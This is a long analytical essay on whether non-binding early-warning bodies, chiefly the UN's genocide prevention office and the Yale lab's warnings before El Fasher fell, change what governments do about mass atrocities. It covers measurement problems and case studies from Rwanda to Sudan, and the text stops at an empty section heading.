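# Do non-binding early-warning bodies change what governments do about mass atrocities and other catastrophic risks?

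## What these bodies do, and how to tell whether a warning mattered

An early-warning body is an organisation or office whose task is to detect a coming harm and tell decision-makers in time for them to act. The United Nations has one for genocide. Others watch for famine, epidemics, financial crises, volcanic eruptions and asteroids, and governments have lately begun to set them up for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of these bodies can warn a government that a catastrophe is coming but have no legal power to make it act. Whether their warnings change what governments do, and whether fewer people die as a result, are factual questions that are harder to answer than they look.

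Judging whether warnings work requires a definition of a warning, because otherwise every memo that expresses concern would count. No common definition exists, as researchers at University College London observe in the Anticipation Hub's *Warnings as Social Processes*, though they suspect that none is needed. Here, a formal warning is one that a body issues under a set procedure, in its own name, to a named recipient or to the public. The recipient is the government, council or official with the power to act. A warning is non-binding if it creates no legal duty on the recipient to do what the body recommends. This includes warnings under an "act or explain" rule, which requires some recipients to either follow a recommendation or give reasons for not following it.

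Early-warning bodies can't order a state to stop what it is doing, as a court can, or fine a firm or shut it down, as a regulator can. They are more like secret intelligence services, since much of those services' work is warning and no president has to obey them. But intelligence services warn their own government in private, so outsiders usually can't check what they said or when, which makes their record very hard to judge.

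Laws can refer to non-binding warnings. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025), from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, ranks countries by how likely armed groups are to begin killing civilians there on a large scale. The US Global Fragility Act of 2019 tells the president to choose priority countries partly on indicators of violence or fragility, and it gives the project's ranking as an example of a suitable indicator. A country's rank, however high, does not oblige the president to do anything for that country.

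### From danger to outcome

A warning can only save lives by way of a sequence of steps, and each of them can fail.

1. Detect. Somebody has to notice the danger. US embassies have tended to report on the capital and miss the countryside, reportedly including the embassy in Rwanda in 1994.
2. Issue. The body has to decide that the evidence is good enough and put its name to a warning.
3. Reach the recipient. The warning has to get to someone with the power to act, through offices full of other people's urgent papers.
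4. Decide. The recipient has to believe the warning and choose a response.
5. Act. Money, food, troops or evacuation orders have to arrive in time.
6. Change the harm. The response has to work. Perpetrators can carry on killing under sanctions, and aid can fail to get past a siege.

If each of the six steps worked four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A body can therefore do its own part well and still achieve few results.

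Writers on intelligence often use a coarser division. According to a CIA (2025) review of the casebook *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, a Type A failure occurs when the service doesn't detect and communicate the threat, and a Type B failure occurs when policymakers don't act on what they heard. The review also repeats a remark attributed to Henry Kissinger, "You warned me, but you did not convince me." The two types help assign blame, but they don't cover a government that acts promptly and still fails, which can happen when the danger is an army.

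Governments can also respond well without a good warning. Before Kenya's 2007 election, most analysts expected some violence, but none foresaw its scale or speed, and policymakers had no plans and no money set aside. In *Preventing Genocide* (US Holocaust Memorial Museum, 2008), the Genocide Prevention Task Force, a panel that included former US officials, still called the international response impressive but said nobody could have counted on it.

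### Four levels of effect

*A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) argues that the usual test of whether a warning "worked", whether it prevented the disaster, is too blunt because warnings differ a great deal in what their senders intend. Some senders only claim to know what is happening, while others also say why the recipient should care or what it should do. Another chapter of the same book, *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, treats a warning as an attempt to win attention, shift attitudes and mobilise action. Attitudes are hard to observe from outside, so a government's public statements have to stand in for them. Adding deaths gives four levels of effect: attention, public statements, action and deaths.

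*Attention* means that the recipient notices the warning, as when a minister asks for a briefing or a council puts the country on its agenda. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* describes the project's main purpose as drawing attention to countries at risk of a new outbreak of killing.

*Stated policy* means that the recipient says something different from before, in a resolution, condemnation, promise or published plan.

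*Resources or action* means practical steps, such as a donor releasing money, a government closing a border or evacuating a valley, or a mediator flying out.

*Lives* means that fewer people die than would have died otherwise. A yes-or-no count of disasters is a poor measure of this. The Early Warning Project counts an episode as a mass killing when armed groups deliberately kill at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians within 12 months, targeting them as members of a group. A response that cut the deaths from 50,000 to 5,000 would save 45,000 lives, but the episode would still count as one mass killing.

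Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. Many well-attended meetings lead to no action. Meyer (2020) notes in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* that many experts are content with being heard and understood, and don't press for anyone to accept their advice, give it priority or act on it. Governments can also act on a warning without responding publicly. For example, a foreign minister might read a warning and quietly telephone a general, leaving no trace in the press or in any resolution. A researcher who works from public records will tend to miss such actions and give too much weight to speeches.

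### The warning-response gap

The warning-response gap is the difference between what decision-makers heard and what they did in time. Researchers usually trace the phrase to George and Holl (1997), *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, a report for the Carnegie Corporation of New York. According to the report, specialists disagree about what preventive diplomacy covers and which policies work, but they agree that prevention has no chance without early warning. That leaves open how much warning achieves when it does arrive. Saying that a government missed an opportunity is a stronger claim than saying there was a gap, because it assumes that some action available at the time would have worked.

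Complaints about the gap between warning and action have continued since. Participants at a 2016 conference on forecasting atrocities discussed why states fail to act in time even after ample early warning. Their recommendations, listed in the Stanley Center's *Developing a Global Mechanism for Atrocity Forecasting and Prevention* (2016), included assessing whether early action is effective. More recently, Monnier, Benett and colleagues judged in *Warning Without Response*, written for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, that even robust warning systems rarely prompt timely political action. They blame unclear triggers, ambiguous mandates, and decision-makers who ask for more certainty before they act. They add that sometimes the only obstacle is a lack of people and equipment for a quick response.

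When governments don't act on warnings, more warning can seem pointless. According to the task force, many students of genocide say that "early warning is not the problem." Knowing that a country is in danger seems easy compared with winning political support for early action, getting a bureaucracy to move quickly, or finding a policy that stops an escalation. The task force itself thought it relatively easy to name the one to two dozen countries at highest risk.

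Instead of asking whether warning is the biggest problem, the members asked whether the US government could improve its warning systems in ways that would raise the chances of preventing genocide, and they said yes. That's a reasonable question, but even a tiny increase in those chances would be enough for a yes.

Some of the task force's own evidence supports the sceptics. Since 1999 the US National Intelligence Council had issued a classified Atrocities Watchlist every quarter. Several current and former officials couldn't recall ever seeing or hearing of it. Those who knew it mostly thought it accurate, but said it rarely named a place that policymakers didn't already know was in great danger. The task force concluded that the list added only marginal value because it was weakly linked to any process for deciding what to do.

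It therefore proposed an "automatic trigger", a threshold fixed in advance at which officials must respond. For the most acute warnings, the deputies of the main national security departments would have to meet and discuss options. For less acute ones, a lower-level committee would prepare crisis plans. When a country first appeared on the list, officials would collect more information and plan for prevention. At every stage, officials could still discount the warning or decide that existing policy was enough. In terms of the four levels, the trigger guarantees only attention and some planning.

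Officials sometimes prefer not to know, and they shield their superiors from knowing, because "nobody told me" is an easier defence than "I knew and chose not to act". A compulsory meeting takes away the easier defence, so it may be worth more than it sounds. The proposal couldn't determine whether ministers then act or simply record better reasons for not acting.

Meyer and his co-authors studied cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014 and found that the literature tends to overestimate how many warnings governments received. Many of the warnings were vague or hedged. A paragraph on page nine of an embassy report reads like a clear warning once everyone knows what happened. If this is right, part of the apparent failure to respond to warnings is a shortage of clear warnings, and an analyst has to check what the original document said and when it was written.

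### Why the effect is hard to measure

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. This is most obvious when asking whether a warning saved lives, but it applies just as much to whether it drew a government's attention. If a watchlist mostly names countries that are already in the news, a minister who worries about one of them may be responding to the news coverage rather than the watchlist.

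Researchers also study disasters far more than quiet years. Someone who starts with a genocide and traces it back to a warning that officials ignored will find that warnings fail, even if most warnings succeed, because the successes never enter the sample. Fortna, in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), criticized a similar habit in arguments about peacekeepers. Opponents pointed to the dramatic failures that fill the news. The supporters' literature compared missions with one another and left out wars where no peacekeepers were sent.

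A warning that people heed can look exactly like a false alarm. If a militia stands down after a warning, for example, observers may conclude that it was never going to attack. Low probabilities make the two even harder to tell apart. In December 2025 the Early Warning Project put the chance of a new mass killing in India before the end of 2026 at 7.5%, as The Wire reported in *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*. India ranked fourth on the list, the highest of any country without large-scale killing already under way. Yet if the forecast is accurate, more than nine in ten countries at that level of risk will see no new mass killing even if everybody ignores the warning. If a response halved the risk, the chance of no new mass killing would rise from 92.5% to 96.25%. By the usual statistical rules of thumb, a researcher would need around 600 warned and 600 unwarned cases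 to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and the world has only about 200 countries.

Apparent false alarms also do harm. Meyer mentions that many in Britain at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic still remembered accusations of overreaction to the 2009 swine flu, which had turned out milder than expected. But officials whose job is to warn also have a reason to warn too often, since nobody forgives them for missing a major disaster. In the mathematical model in *Warning Against Recurring Risks* (2020), whose motivating case is the World Health Organization, an agency with private information must weigh the response it wants today against the reputation for accuracy it will need next time. Because bodies weigh these pressures when deciding whether to speak, the warnings on record are not a representative sample of the dangers they saw.

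The biggest problem with simple statistics is that warnings go to the worst cases. Myanmar and Sudan, both among the top three countries on the 2025 list, already had mass killings in progress. A body that does its job well will warn about the places where people are most likely to die, so warnings and deaths will be correlated even if the warnings help.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an early-warning body sends formal warnings to 20 of 40 countries. Before the warnings, half of the 40 were at high risk of mass killing and half were at low risk. The body focuses on the high-risk countries, which receive 16 of the 20 warnings. The table shows how many countries in each group then suffer a mass killing.

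| Risk before any warning | Warned | Unwarned |
|---|---|---|
| High | 8 of 16 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Low | 0 of 4 (0%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
| All countries | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |

Among countries that started at the same risk, killing was less common where there had been a warning. It broke out in 50% of warned high-risk countries and 75% of unwarned ones. Among low-risk countries, the figures were 0% and 12.5%. The bottom row combines the two groups and makes warnings look harmful, with killing in 40% of warned countries and only 25% of the others. This is misleading because most of the warned countries were high-risk and most of the others were low-risk.

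The warnings prevented an estimated four to five mass killings. If the 16 warned high-risk countries had suffered mass killings at the same rate as the unwarned ones (75%), 12 of them would have had one. The four warned low-risk countries would have added half a case on average. The expected total is therefore 12.5, compared with 8 actual cases.

This favorable result is fragile because it depends on just four countries, the high-risk ones that got no warning. If two of them had suffered killings instead of three, their rate would have been 50%, and the benefit among high-risk countries would have disappeared. The result also assumes that "high risk" means the same thing in both columns. If the body used private information to pick the very worst of the high-risk countries, the comparison understates the benefit. But the body may instead have picked places where leaders were already inclined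 to negotiate, since a warning there had some prospect of success, and in that case the comparison overstates the benefit.

Studies of peacekeeping face the same problem. Fortna examined whether fighting resumed after civil wars had stopped. After the Cold War, it resumed in 36% of cases with UN peacekeepers (9 of 25) and 37% of those without (11 of 30). These similar rates are misleading because the UN seldom sent peacekeepers where one side had won outright, and peace tends to last after outright victories. Among wars that ended with no clear winner, fighting resumed in half of the cases without UN peacekeepers and about a third of those with them. Fortna compares this to medicine, where sicker patients are more likely to receive care, so a fair trial has to account for how ill patients were before treatment.

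After she controlled for the war's outcome, its death toll, the country's level of development and several other factors, the risk of renewed war was about half as high where UN peacekeepers were present. The estimate is statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and it rests on some fifty cases. Over the whole period since the Second World War, war resumed slightly more often with UN peacekeepers (43%) than without them (40%). The adjusted estimate for that period associates peacekeepers with a lower risk, but the difference could be due to chance. For the years after the Cold War, the estimated reduction in risk is almost 70% when non-UN missions are included, and 84% when peacekeepers are also credited with peace that lasted after they left.

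None of this is evidence that warnings reduce killing, because peacekeepers are physically present and often armed, whereas a warning is a document that may go unread.

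## The United Nations office on genocide prevention, 2004 to 2026

Since 2004, the United Nations has had an official whose job is to warn of genocide. Secretary-General Kofi Annan announced his plan for preventing genocide that April, ten years after the genocide in Rwanda and during mass killing in Darfur, in western Sudan. An inquiry into Rwanda had found that the UN had information before the killing began, but that it didn't reach the people who could act on it, including the Security Council, whose fifteen member states can send peacekeepers or authorise force. The post of Special Adviser on the Prevention of Genocide was created partly to get such information to them, according to *Why the United Nations Keeps Failing Victims of Atrocity Crimes*, a Just Security article by Karen Smith, a South African scholar who later worked alongside the adviser.

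The UN had tried early warning before, and member states had mostly disliked it. *The Evolution of Mass Atrocity Early Warning in the UN Secretariat* (McLoughlin, Gifkins and Bellamy, 2023) describes an Office for Research and the Collection of Information that opened in the late 1980s with forty staff. The United States and the Soviet Union both objected to a UN office that gathered intelligence. Other departments kept recalling the staff they had lent it, and a new Secretary-General closed it in 1992. Its work passed to the Department of Political Affairs, where a 2006 review found that desk officers had about ninety minutes a day for monitoring and research, which most of them had to divide among five countries.

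Annan set out the new adviser's tasks in a letter to the president of the Security Council on 13 July 2004. Irvin-Erickson and Verdeja, in *An Assessment of the UN Office on Genocide Prevention*, list four:

1. Collect existing information, mainly from inside the UN, on massive violations of human rights and humanitarian law "of ethnic and racial origin" that might lead to genocide.
2. Act as an early-warning mechanism for the Secretary-General and, through him, for the Security Council.
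3. Recommend to the Council, again through the Secretary-General, ways to prevent or halt genocide.
4. Work with the rest of the UN on prevention, and improve how it analyses and handles this kind of information.

The adviser was to do all this "without excessive publicity". The adviser can warn that a genocide might happen but has no authority to declare that one has happened.

The second and third tasks both go through the Secretary-General, so he decides whether the Council hears anything. Officials chose this arrangement deliberately, according to Craig Mokhiber, a former director of the UN human rights office in New York who took part in the discussions in 2004. *The United Nations Early Warning Mechanism for the Prevention of Genocide* (Elbasri, 2024) repeats his account that the original plan was for an independent expert who would report straight to the Council. He says the Secretariat's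 political officials wanted an adviser who answered to the Secretary-General instead, because an independent expert might anger Council members.

In 2008 the UN added a second adviser, for the "responsibility to protect". Under this principle, which all member states endorsed in 2005, a state must protect its people from atrocity crimes, and other states must help it do so or step in when it plainly fails. The two advisers have had a joint office since 2010, but the genocide adviser has a higher rank and a UN salary. The other post paid one dollar a year, so most of its holders kept full-time jobs elsewhere.

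The office has normally had fewer than 15 staff, all in New York. Its regular budget was about $1.7 million in 2009 and has since reached $2.8 million a year. Governments also donate money, and these donations peaked at $880,000 in 2022. The $2.8 million is about $14,500 for each of the UN's 193 member states. Some senior UN officials told Irvin-Erickson and Verdeja that this funding was generous by UN standards, while others said it was too little for the job.

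### How the office produces a warning

In 2009 the office drew up an eight-point checklist for assessing the risk of genocide. In 2014 it replaced the checklist with the Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes, which also covers crimes against humanity, war crimes and ethnic cleansing. The Framework has 14 risk factors, each with its own indicators. Elbasri explains that two of the factors are specific to genocide. One is a history of serious discrimination against a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, with indicators such as laws that segregate the group or past atrocities that went unpunished. The other is evidence of an intent to destroy the group. For this factor, analysts look for documents or speeches that incite violence, policies that take children from their families, and attacks on the group's homes, farms and religious sites.

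In the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's podcast interview *EVAP Ep 55 Special Adviser Beyani* (2026), Chaloka Beyani, the current genocide adviser, described how an assessment becomes a warning. His office has no field staff, so it gathers reports from other UN bodies, including the UN's senior representatives in more than 100 countries, and compares them with the Framework. If the risk looks serious, the adviser sends the Secretary-General an advisory note setting out the indicators, the risks and the recommended action. The Secretary-General may act on the note himself or forward it to the Council. Before making a public statement, the adviser shows the text to other departments and notifies the Secretary-General.

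This sounds more orderly than the process Smith saw between 2019 and 2021. She wrote that the office had no clear procedure for deciding when to warn or whether to do so by public statement, private note or quiet diplomacy. There was also an unwritten rule against warning when the rest of the UN opposed it. The office has a detailed method for judging risk, but no score on the Framework obliges the adviser to write a note, and nothing obliges the Secretary-General to pass it on.

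Most of this work is not public. In 2022 the office sent 20 internal notes to the Secretary-General and issued 15 public statements on situations of concern. Researchers generally can't read the notes, which are the office's main product under the adviser's mandate.

### Four crises

McLoughlin and colleagues asked whether better warning inside the UN led to better responses. They compared four crises, one from each decade since the 1990s, and concluded that the failures in Rwanda and Darfur came partly from poor warning, while more recent failures came from a lack of political will. The office didn't exist during the Rwandan genocide or the first year of the Darfur conflict, so those two cases show how the UN responded without it.

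In January 1994, an informant from the Interahamwe, a Hutu militia in Rwanda, described its preparations to kill Tutsis throughout the country. He knew where it kept its weapons and that it had lists of targets. Roméo Dallaire, who led the UN peacekeepers, cabled the peacekeeping department in New York and asked to seize the weapons. Officials there met hurriedly, but they opposed anything beyond the mission's mandate and didn't want to risk a fight after a disastrous intervention in Somalia. They kept the warning within the department because they also feared that telling the Security Council, where Rwanda's government had a seat, would expose the informant. UN human rights investigators had separately concluded in 1993 that the term "genocide" might apply to the attacks on Tutsis, but nobody passed their report to the departments in New York. About 800,000 Tutsis and moderate Hutus were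 murdered in the genocide that began in April.

McLoughlin and colleagues argue that the cable was easier to set aside because there was no method for assessing genocide risk. That was probably part of the problem. But the officials who called a hurried meeting about the cable understood that it was serious. Their reasons for holding back, such as the mandate and the memory of Somalia, had little to do with analysis, and a risk assessment would not have changed them.

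**Darfur, 2003–04.** For the first six months of the war, the UN had almost nobody in Darfur, and Sudan's government kept journalists out. Amnesty International and a few news outlets gave the first international warnings. Mukesh Kapila, the UN's coordinator in Khartoum, had only patchy information in mid-2003. By late that year he was reporting to the UN's head of political affairs in New York that the war had affected a million people and that aircraft were attacking civilians, which suggested the government was involved. The political department still treated the violence as tribal fighting, while the UN's humanitarian office called it a political emergency. This disagreement let governments choose the account they preferred, and Britain and the United States chose the tribal one, which suited their efforts to end a separate war between northern and southern Sudan.

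When Kapila approached member states, he found that they already had extensive intelligence on destroyed villages. They told him "not to rock the boat". This casts doubt on the idea that better analysis from the UN would have made the difference. In March 2004, just before the tenth anniversary of the Rwandan genocide, Kapila compared Darfur to Rwanda in a press interview. The interview quickly drew media attention, particularly in the United States. But the UN still could not persuade governments to take effective action, even after the US Secretary of State called the killing genocide. Less than four months after Kapila's interview, Annan asked his new adviser to avoid excessive publicity.

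**Côte d'Ivoire, 2010–11.** President Laurent Gbagbo lost an election and refused to leave. Soldiers and militias on each side attacked the other side's supporters, often along ethnic lines. Francis Deng, the genocide adviser, and Edward Luck, the adviser on the responsibility to protect, issued public warnings on 29 December 2010 and 19 January 2011. In December they mentioned incitement by political leaders and reports that the homes of Gbagbo's opponents in Abidjan had been marked to show the occupants' ethnicity. In January the Secretary-General asked the Security Council for 2,000 more peacekeepers, and it agreed. On 30 March the Council authorised the mission to use "all necessary means" to protect civilians in imminent danger.

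McLoughlin and colleagues think that the office's analysis helped bring this about and that the response prevented an escalation. McLoughlin and Gifkins (2023), in *Mass Atrocity Early Warning in the UN Secretariat*, go further and describe a timely response that halted atrocities. Their main evidence for the office's influence is that the Secretary-General's letter to the Council closely resembles the advisers' language where it describes state broadcasts inciting violence against ethnic, religious and political groups.

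The letter has simpler explanations. A UN peacekeeping mission was already in the country and was reporting in real time, including on probable mass graves. Its head had asked New York for more troops in December, and the Secretary-General was passing on that request. The mission's own staff had come under attack, which would have been a reason to reinforce it even without a checklist for genocide. Human rights groups were publishing similar findings, so the advisers and the Secretary-General may have sounded alike because they were reading the same reports. The West African regional bloc and the African Union had both pressed for action before the Council's strongest decision, in March.

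The office may still have helped, for example by making the danger harder for reluctant Council members to dismiss. But the published evidence shows only that its warning came before the response. It is also unclear how much the response achieved at first, since the situation kept getting worse from January to March, after the Council had approved the extra troops.

**Ethiopia, 2020–21.** The UN human rights office had been concerned about Ethiopia since 2018. In 2020 the northern region of Tigray held its own election against the federal government's wishes. The government froze the region's funds, and both sides threatened war. Fighting began in early November. On 12 November the UN's advisers publicly warned of ethnic profiling and ethnically motivated attacks, and said the country's path raised the risk of genocide and other atrocity crimes.

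Council members discussed the war that November and December under "any other business", without putting it on the formal agenda. In April 2021 they issued a press statement of concern. The Secretary-General spoke privately to Ethiopia's prime minister, with no visible effect. Almost a year into the war, Ethiopia expelled seven senior UN officials, while atrocities and famine continued. The warnings may have produced some attention and a little stated policy, but nothing that protected anyone in Tigray.

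McLoughlin and colleagues call the warning timely. That's fair for the human rights office, but the advisers' public statement came more than a week after the fighting started. Adama Dieng, the previous adviser on genocide, had left in August, and an acting adviser was covering until Alice Wairimu Nderitu took over in November. It is impossible to know whether a permanent adviser would have spoken earlier.

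Their explanation for the poor response, a lack of political will, also mostly restates what happened, because they infer the lack of will from the lack of action. The contrast with Côte d'Ivoire suggests a more specific explanation. There, the Council had a force on the ground, a commander asking for reinforcements, and regional organisations that wanted it to act, so it could respond by expanding an existing operation. In Ethiopia, it would have had to start from nothing against the wishes of a hostile government.

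Four cases can't settle this, and they were chosen to illustrate stages in the UN's development, not to test a theory. Bellamy and Luck, cited in the same study, had found earlier that warnings were ample in some of the worst failures, such as Rwanda and Sri Lanka, and scarcer where prevention went better. This could be because dangerous situations attract more warnings, but in any case the finding doesn't support the view that more information leads to more action.

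### Kenya, 2007–08

Supporters of the responsibility to protect often cite Kenya as a success. Violence broke out after a disputed presidential election in December 2007, and Kofi Annan, who had left the UN by then, mediated a power-sharing agreement. Deng, the genocide adviser, had some part, since Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon sent him to report on the crisis.

But Deng was reporting on violence that had already started, and its scale had surprised analysts and governments. Kenya is therefore some evidence that fast diplomacy can work, but very weak evidence for early warning. There is no sign that Deng's reports prompted the mediation.

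### An office on the margins

Irvin-Erickson and Verdeja carried out the fullest outside assessment of the office for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Between October 2023 and April 2024 they interviewed more than 50 people, including former advisers and staff, UN officials, diplomats, campaigners and scholars. Nearly all asked for anonymity. Irvin-Erickson and Verdeja concluded that the office "is not a central actor" in current work on preventing atrocities.

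Some of the reasons are practical. The office has too few staff, and they have too little training as analysts and no link to UN missions in the field. Other reasons are political. The Secretary-General's office, they found, values the adviser as a symbol but doesn't prioritise atrocity prevention when it might antagonise a powerful government. One former adviser called the adviser's office "window dressing". Some UN agencies would rather not have the adviser present, because they think it implies that genocide is under way.

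Interviewees also said that the office had drifted towards safer subjects, chiefly hate speech and work with religious leaders, because donors will fund workshops on them and no government takes offence. Some of this work may well be useful. The office has helped several African governments set up national committees on preventing genocide, and Irvin-Erickson and Verdeja cite research that credits such committees with calming local conflicts. Local campaigners said that the adviser's public support gave them standing at home, and it may make the authorities less likely to harass them. But none of this gives the Security Council early warning, and interviewees complained that other organisations could do it just as well.

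The office disputes much of the assessment. It didn't answer the researchers' written questions in 2023, but it commented on drafts in July and October 2024. Staff said the adviser attends the Secretary-General's weekly task-force meetings, and the office has taken part in his senior committees since 2019 and contributes analysis there. They also said the office still works on early warning and has an internal strategic plan. They responded to the criticism that it ignores good outside forecasters by saying it is allowed to use only UN sources.

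Smith's account partly conflicts with this. She wrote in Just Security that neither adviser was a standing member of the Secretary-General's executive committee and that staff often missed meetings on particular countries, sometimes because they weren't invited. Both accounts could be true, since an office can take part in a committee without a permanent seat. Irvin-Erickson and Verdeja point out that attending a meeting doesn't ensure that anyone there takes the office's advice.

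Interviews are imperfect evidence of an office's influence. Former staff may have grudges, and many described bitter quarrels between the two advisers' teams. Still, their accounts should be taken seriously, because several of the people who denied the office's influence had held the advisers' posts or sat in the meetings. Defenders of a quiet adviser can argue that critics don't see influence exercised in private, but these people would have been in a position to know about private successes and would have had strong reason to mention them.

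The office's public output is a poor guide to its influence. It issued fewer than ten statements in most years before Nderitu took over, then 17 in 2022 and 29 in 2023. Many interviewees said it was losing influence inside the UN over roughly the same period.

### The charge of selective silence

An early-warning body that chooses which countries to warn about for political reasons does harm beyond the cases it misses, because governments and the public may start to take its silence as a sign that a country is safe. The most serious accusation of such political selectivity concerns the Palestinians.

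Elbasri argues that the UN has kept Palestinians outside its genocide warning system since 2004. She found only one statement from the office before October 2023 about dehumanising speech against them. Dieng and his colleague Jennifer Welsh issued it during the 2014 war in Gaza, and Elbasri considers it evasive because it attributed the speech to unnamed "individuals" instead of Israeli leaders. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel went to war in Gaza, more than 800 scholars warned within days of a possible genocide. UN human rights experts, who work independently of the Secretary-General, gave similar warnings from 19 October. Nderitu warned of the risk of genocide in Ethiopia on 10 October and in Darfur on 14 November, but Elbasri found no such warning from her about Gaza.

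When asked about this criticism in November 2023, the Secretary-General's spokesman said that only a competent court could label something genocide. The adviser's office gives UN staff the same instruction in a guidance note. But this doesn't answer the critics, who wanted a warning about a risk. The adviser's job is to give such warnings, and Nderitu gave them about other countries without waiting for a court. Juan Méndez, the first adviser, had said years earlier that if he waited until every legal element of genocide was in place, he would by definition have failed to prevent it.

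In 2026, Beyani gave a different reason for the office's silence on Gaza. He told the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect that the office doesn't comment publicly on matters before international courts, and that South Africa's genocide case against Israel is pending. He added that his staff continue to monitor Gaza with the UN human rights office.

This position is more coherent, but South Africa didn't file its case until late December 2023, so the rule can't explain the silence of the first eleven weeks. The rule also perversely means that a state that goes to court because it fears a genocide stops the UN's genocide adviser from talking about it in public, possibly for years.

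Elbasri offers five explanations for the silence. First, the adviser depends on the Secretary-General, whose staff must approve the adviser's reports and statements. Second, no independent committee oversees the adviser's decisions. Annan created an advisory committee in 2006, but it disappeared from UN reports after 2011. Third, Israel and the United States put pressure on Secretaries-General. Fourth, UN officials rarely face legal consequences for failing to warn. Fifth, the Palestinian Authority and Arab governments never asked the UN to apply its warning system to the Palestinians.

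The point about dependence has the best support. It fits Smith's unwritten rule against dissenting from the rest of the UN and the accounts of former staff, who told Irvin-Erickson and Verdeja that worries about the Council had limited what they could say. Elbasri's evidence of direct pressure over genocide warnings consists mostly of parallels, such as Israel's removal from draft UN lists of forces that kill or maim children. She also cites a journalist whose sources said that the Secretary-General had banned the word "genocide" from press statements on Gaza. The spokesman neither confirmed nor denied it. An adviser who answers to the Secretary-General could well have stayed silent without being told to.

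What the adviser wrote privately about Gaza is unknown, which is a drawback of working quietly. If Nderitu sent the Secretary-General a blunt note in October 2023, the office can't show it to the people who accuse it of bias.

### A vacancy and a new adviser

Nderitu left in 2024, and Virginia Gamba of Argentina filled the post on an acting basis. Irvin-Erickson and Verdeja, writing in Just Security, urged the UN to use the vacancy to merge the two advisers' posts into one. They also reported that critics of the office feared Russia, China and Cuba, which have long opposed it, would use the critics' complaints to abolish it. One interviewee doubted that there would ever be enough votes to restore it.

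The UN kept both posts. Beyani, a Zambian international lawyer, took over as genocide adviser in August 2025. In 1994 he was on the board of Oxfam when its staff in Rwanda asked whether they could call the killings genocide. He examined the evidence and concluded that they could.

Beyani said in June 2026 that the office is well connected inside the UN and plays a decisive part in its reviews of countries at risk. No outside assessment has yet tested this, and his predecessors' staff said similar things to Irvin-Erickson and Verdeja. Beyani also defends rarely speaking in public. He says this gives the Secretary-General time to act, and that the office's title is so threatening that any statement leads a government to ask him whether he really means genocide. He saves public statements for critical cases that the Secretary-General and the UN's human rights chief may not have addressed. He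 does not plan to revise the Framework formally because he fears what governments might do to it if they reopened the text. Instead, he will use guidance notes to extend it to subjects such as climate change and artificial intelligence.

He has done more in public on Sudan than on any other case. He has raised Sudan and South Sudan with the Secretary-General and, through him, with the Council. With Dieng, who now advises the African Union on preventing atrocities, he made a joint statement to the UN Human Rights Council. Between them they also took their demands to the army's government in Port Sudan and to the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group that captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025. They asked for a ceasefire, a demilitarised zone and safe routes for civilians and aid. As of June 2026 the two sides were still fighting, each convinced it could win.

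Beyani has also asked the African Union to let him address its Peace and Security Council whenever he sends a note to the UN Security Council, and he believes it agreed. The African Union's founding treaty gives it a right to intervene in member states in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Beyani is still trying to get its members to agree on how they would use this right.

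## El Fasher, 2023 to 2025: accurate warnings and the governments that received them

El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, was the Sudanese army's last major stronghold in Darfur. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that has fought the army since April 2023, besieged the city for more than 500 days and captured it on 26 October 2025. Four days later, UN officials told the Security Council that there had been widespread executions and rape as RSF fighters went from house to house. Tom Fletcher, the UN's humanitarian chief, told the ambassadors that the horror was continuing as they sat there (Mishra 2025, *Blood on the hands*).

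Governments had received warnings of an attack like this for more than two years. The warnings named the city, the attackers and the likely victims, and they reached officials whose job was to follow Sudan. Poor detection therefore can't explain much of what went wrong in El Fasher, though it may explain part of what went wrong in Rwanda.

### The Yale lab's warnings

The most detailed warnings came from the Humanitarian Research Lab at the Yale School of Public Health, which combines satellite images with publicly available information to spot threats to civilians. Its executive director, Nathaniel Raymond, described the warnings to British MPs in June 2026, first in his *Written Testimony* (2026) and then at a hearing, which the House of Commons International Development Committee published as *UK response to atrocity and conflict prevention* (2026). He drew on the lab's correspondence,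 meeting notes and phone records. This is one side's account, and parts of it could be confirmed only from the British government's files.

The lab began work on the war in May 2023 with funding from the US State Department. That spring and summer it documented the RSF's systematic killing of Masalit civilians in West Darfur. Its analysts then traced the pattern of burned settlements and saw that the attacks pointed towards El Fasher. By July they had concluded that the RSF would probably attack the city and the displacement camps around it, where as many as 1.5 million people, mostly Fur and Zaghawa, had sought safety. They expected the army to be unable or unwilling to stop the attack, and ethnic mass killings to follow if the city fell. Seasonal rains had made the roads too poor for the RSF's pickup trucks, so an advance could not begin until the dry season, about four months away.

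Raymond gave this assessment to Security Council members at a private briefing the same month. When British diplomats asked him what might prevent a massacre, he proposed sending a UN rapid-reaction brigade from neighbouring South Sudan. He told them he didn't expect the Council to agree, and no brigade went.

The lab was right about the place, the attackers and the victims, but less accurate about the timing. In November 2023 it concluded that an assault was imminent. The siege began the following spring, and the city did not fall until almost two years after the assessment. An official who remembered that assessment had some excuse for doubting the next urgent warning. The delay also gave governments much more time to act than the lab had expected.

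In January 2024 the lab turned down further State Department funding so that it could issue warnings independently, and it found private donors instead. On 16 April it published a report on arson attacks against nine farming villages west of El Fasher and declared that the siege had begun, though journalists usually date the siege from May. The lab went on to publish nearly 70 reports, about one every nine days, until the RSF had closed off the city with an earthen wall. Raymond counts over two dozen private briefings to British officials from July 2023 onwards. Those briefed included diplomats at the UN, the Foreign Office's Sudan and atrocity prevention teams, and senior aides to David Lammy, who became Foreign Secretary in July 2024.

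### The pause of June 2024

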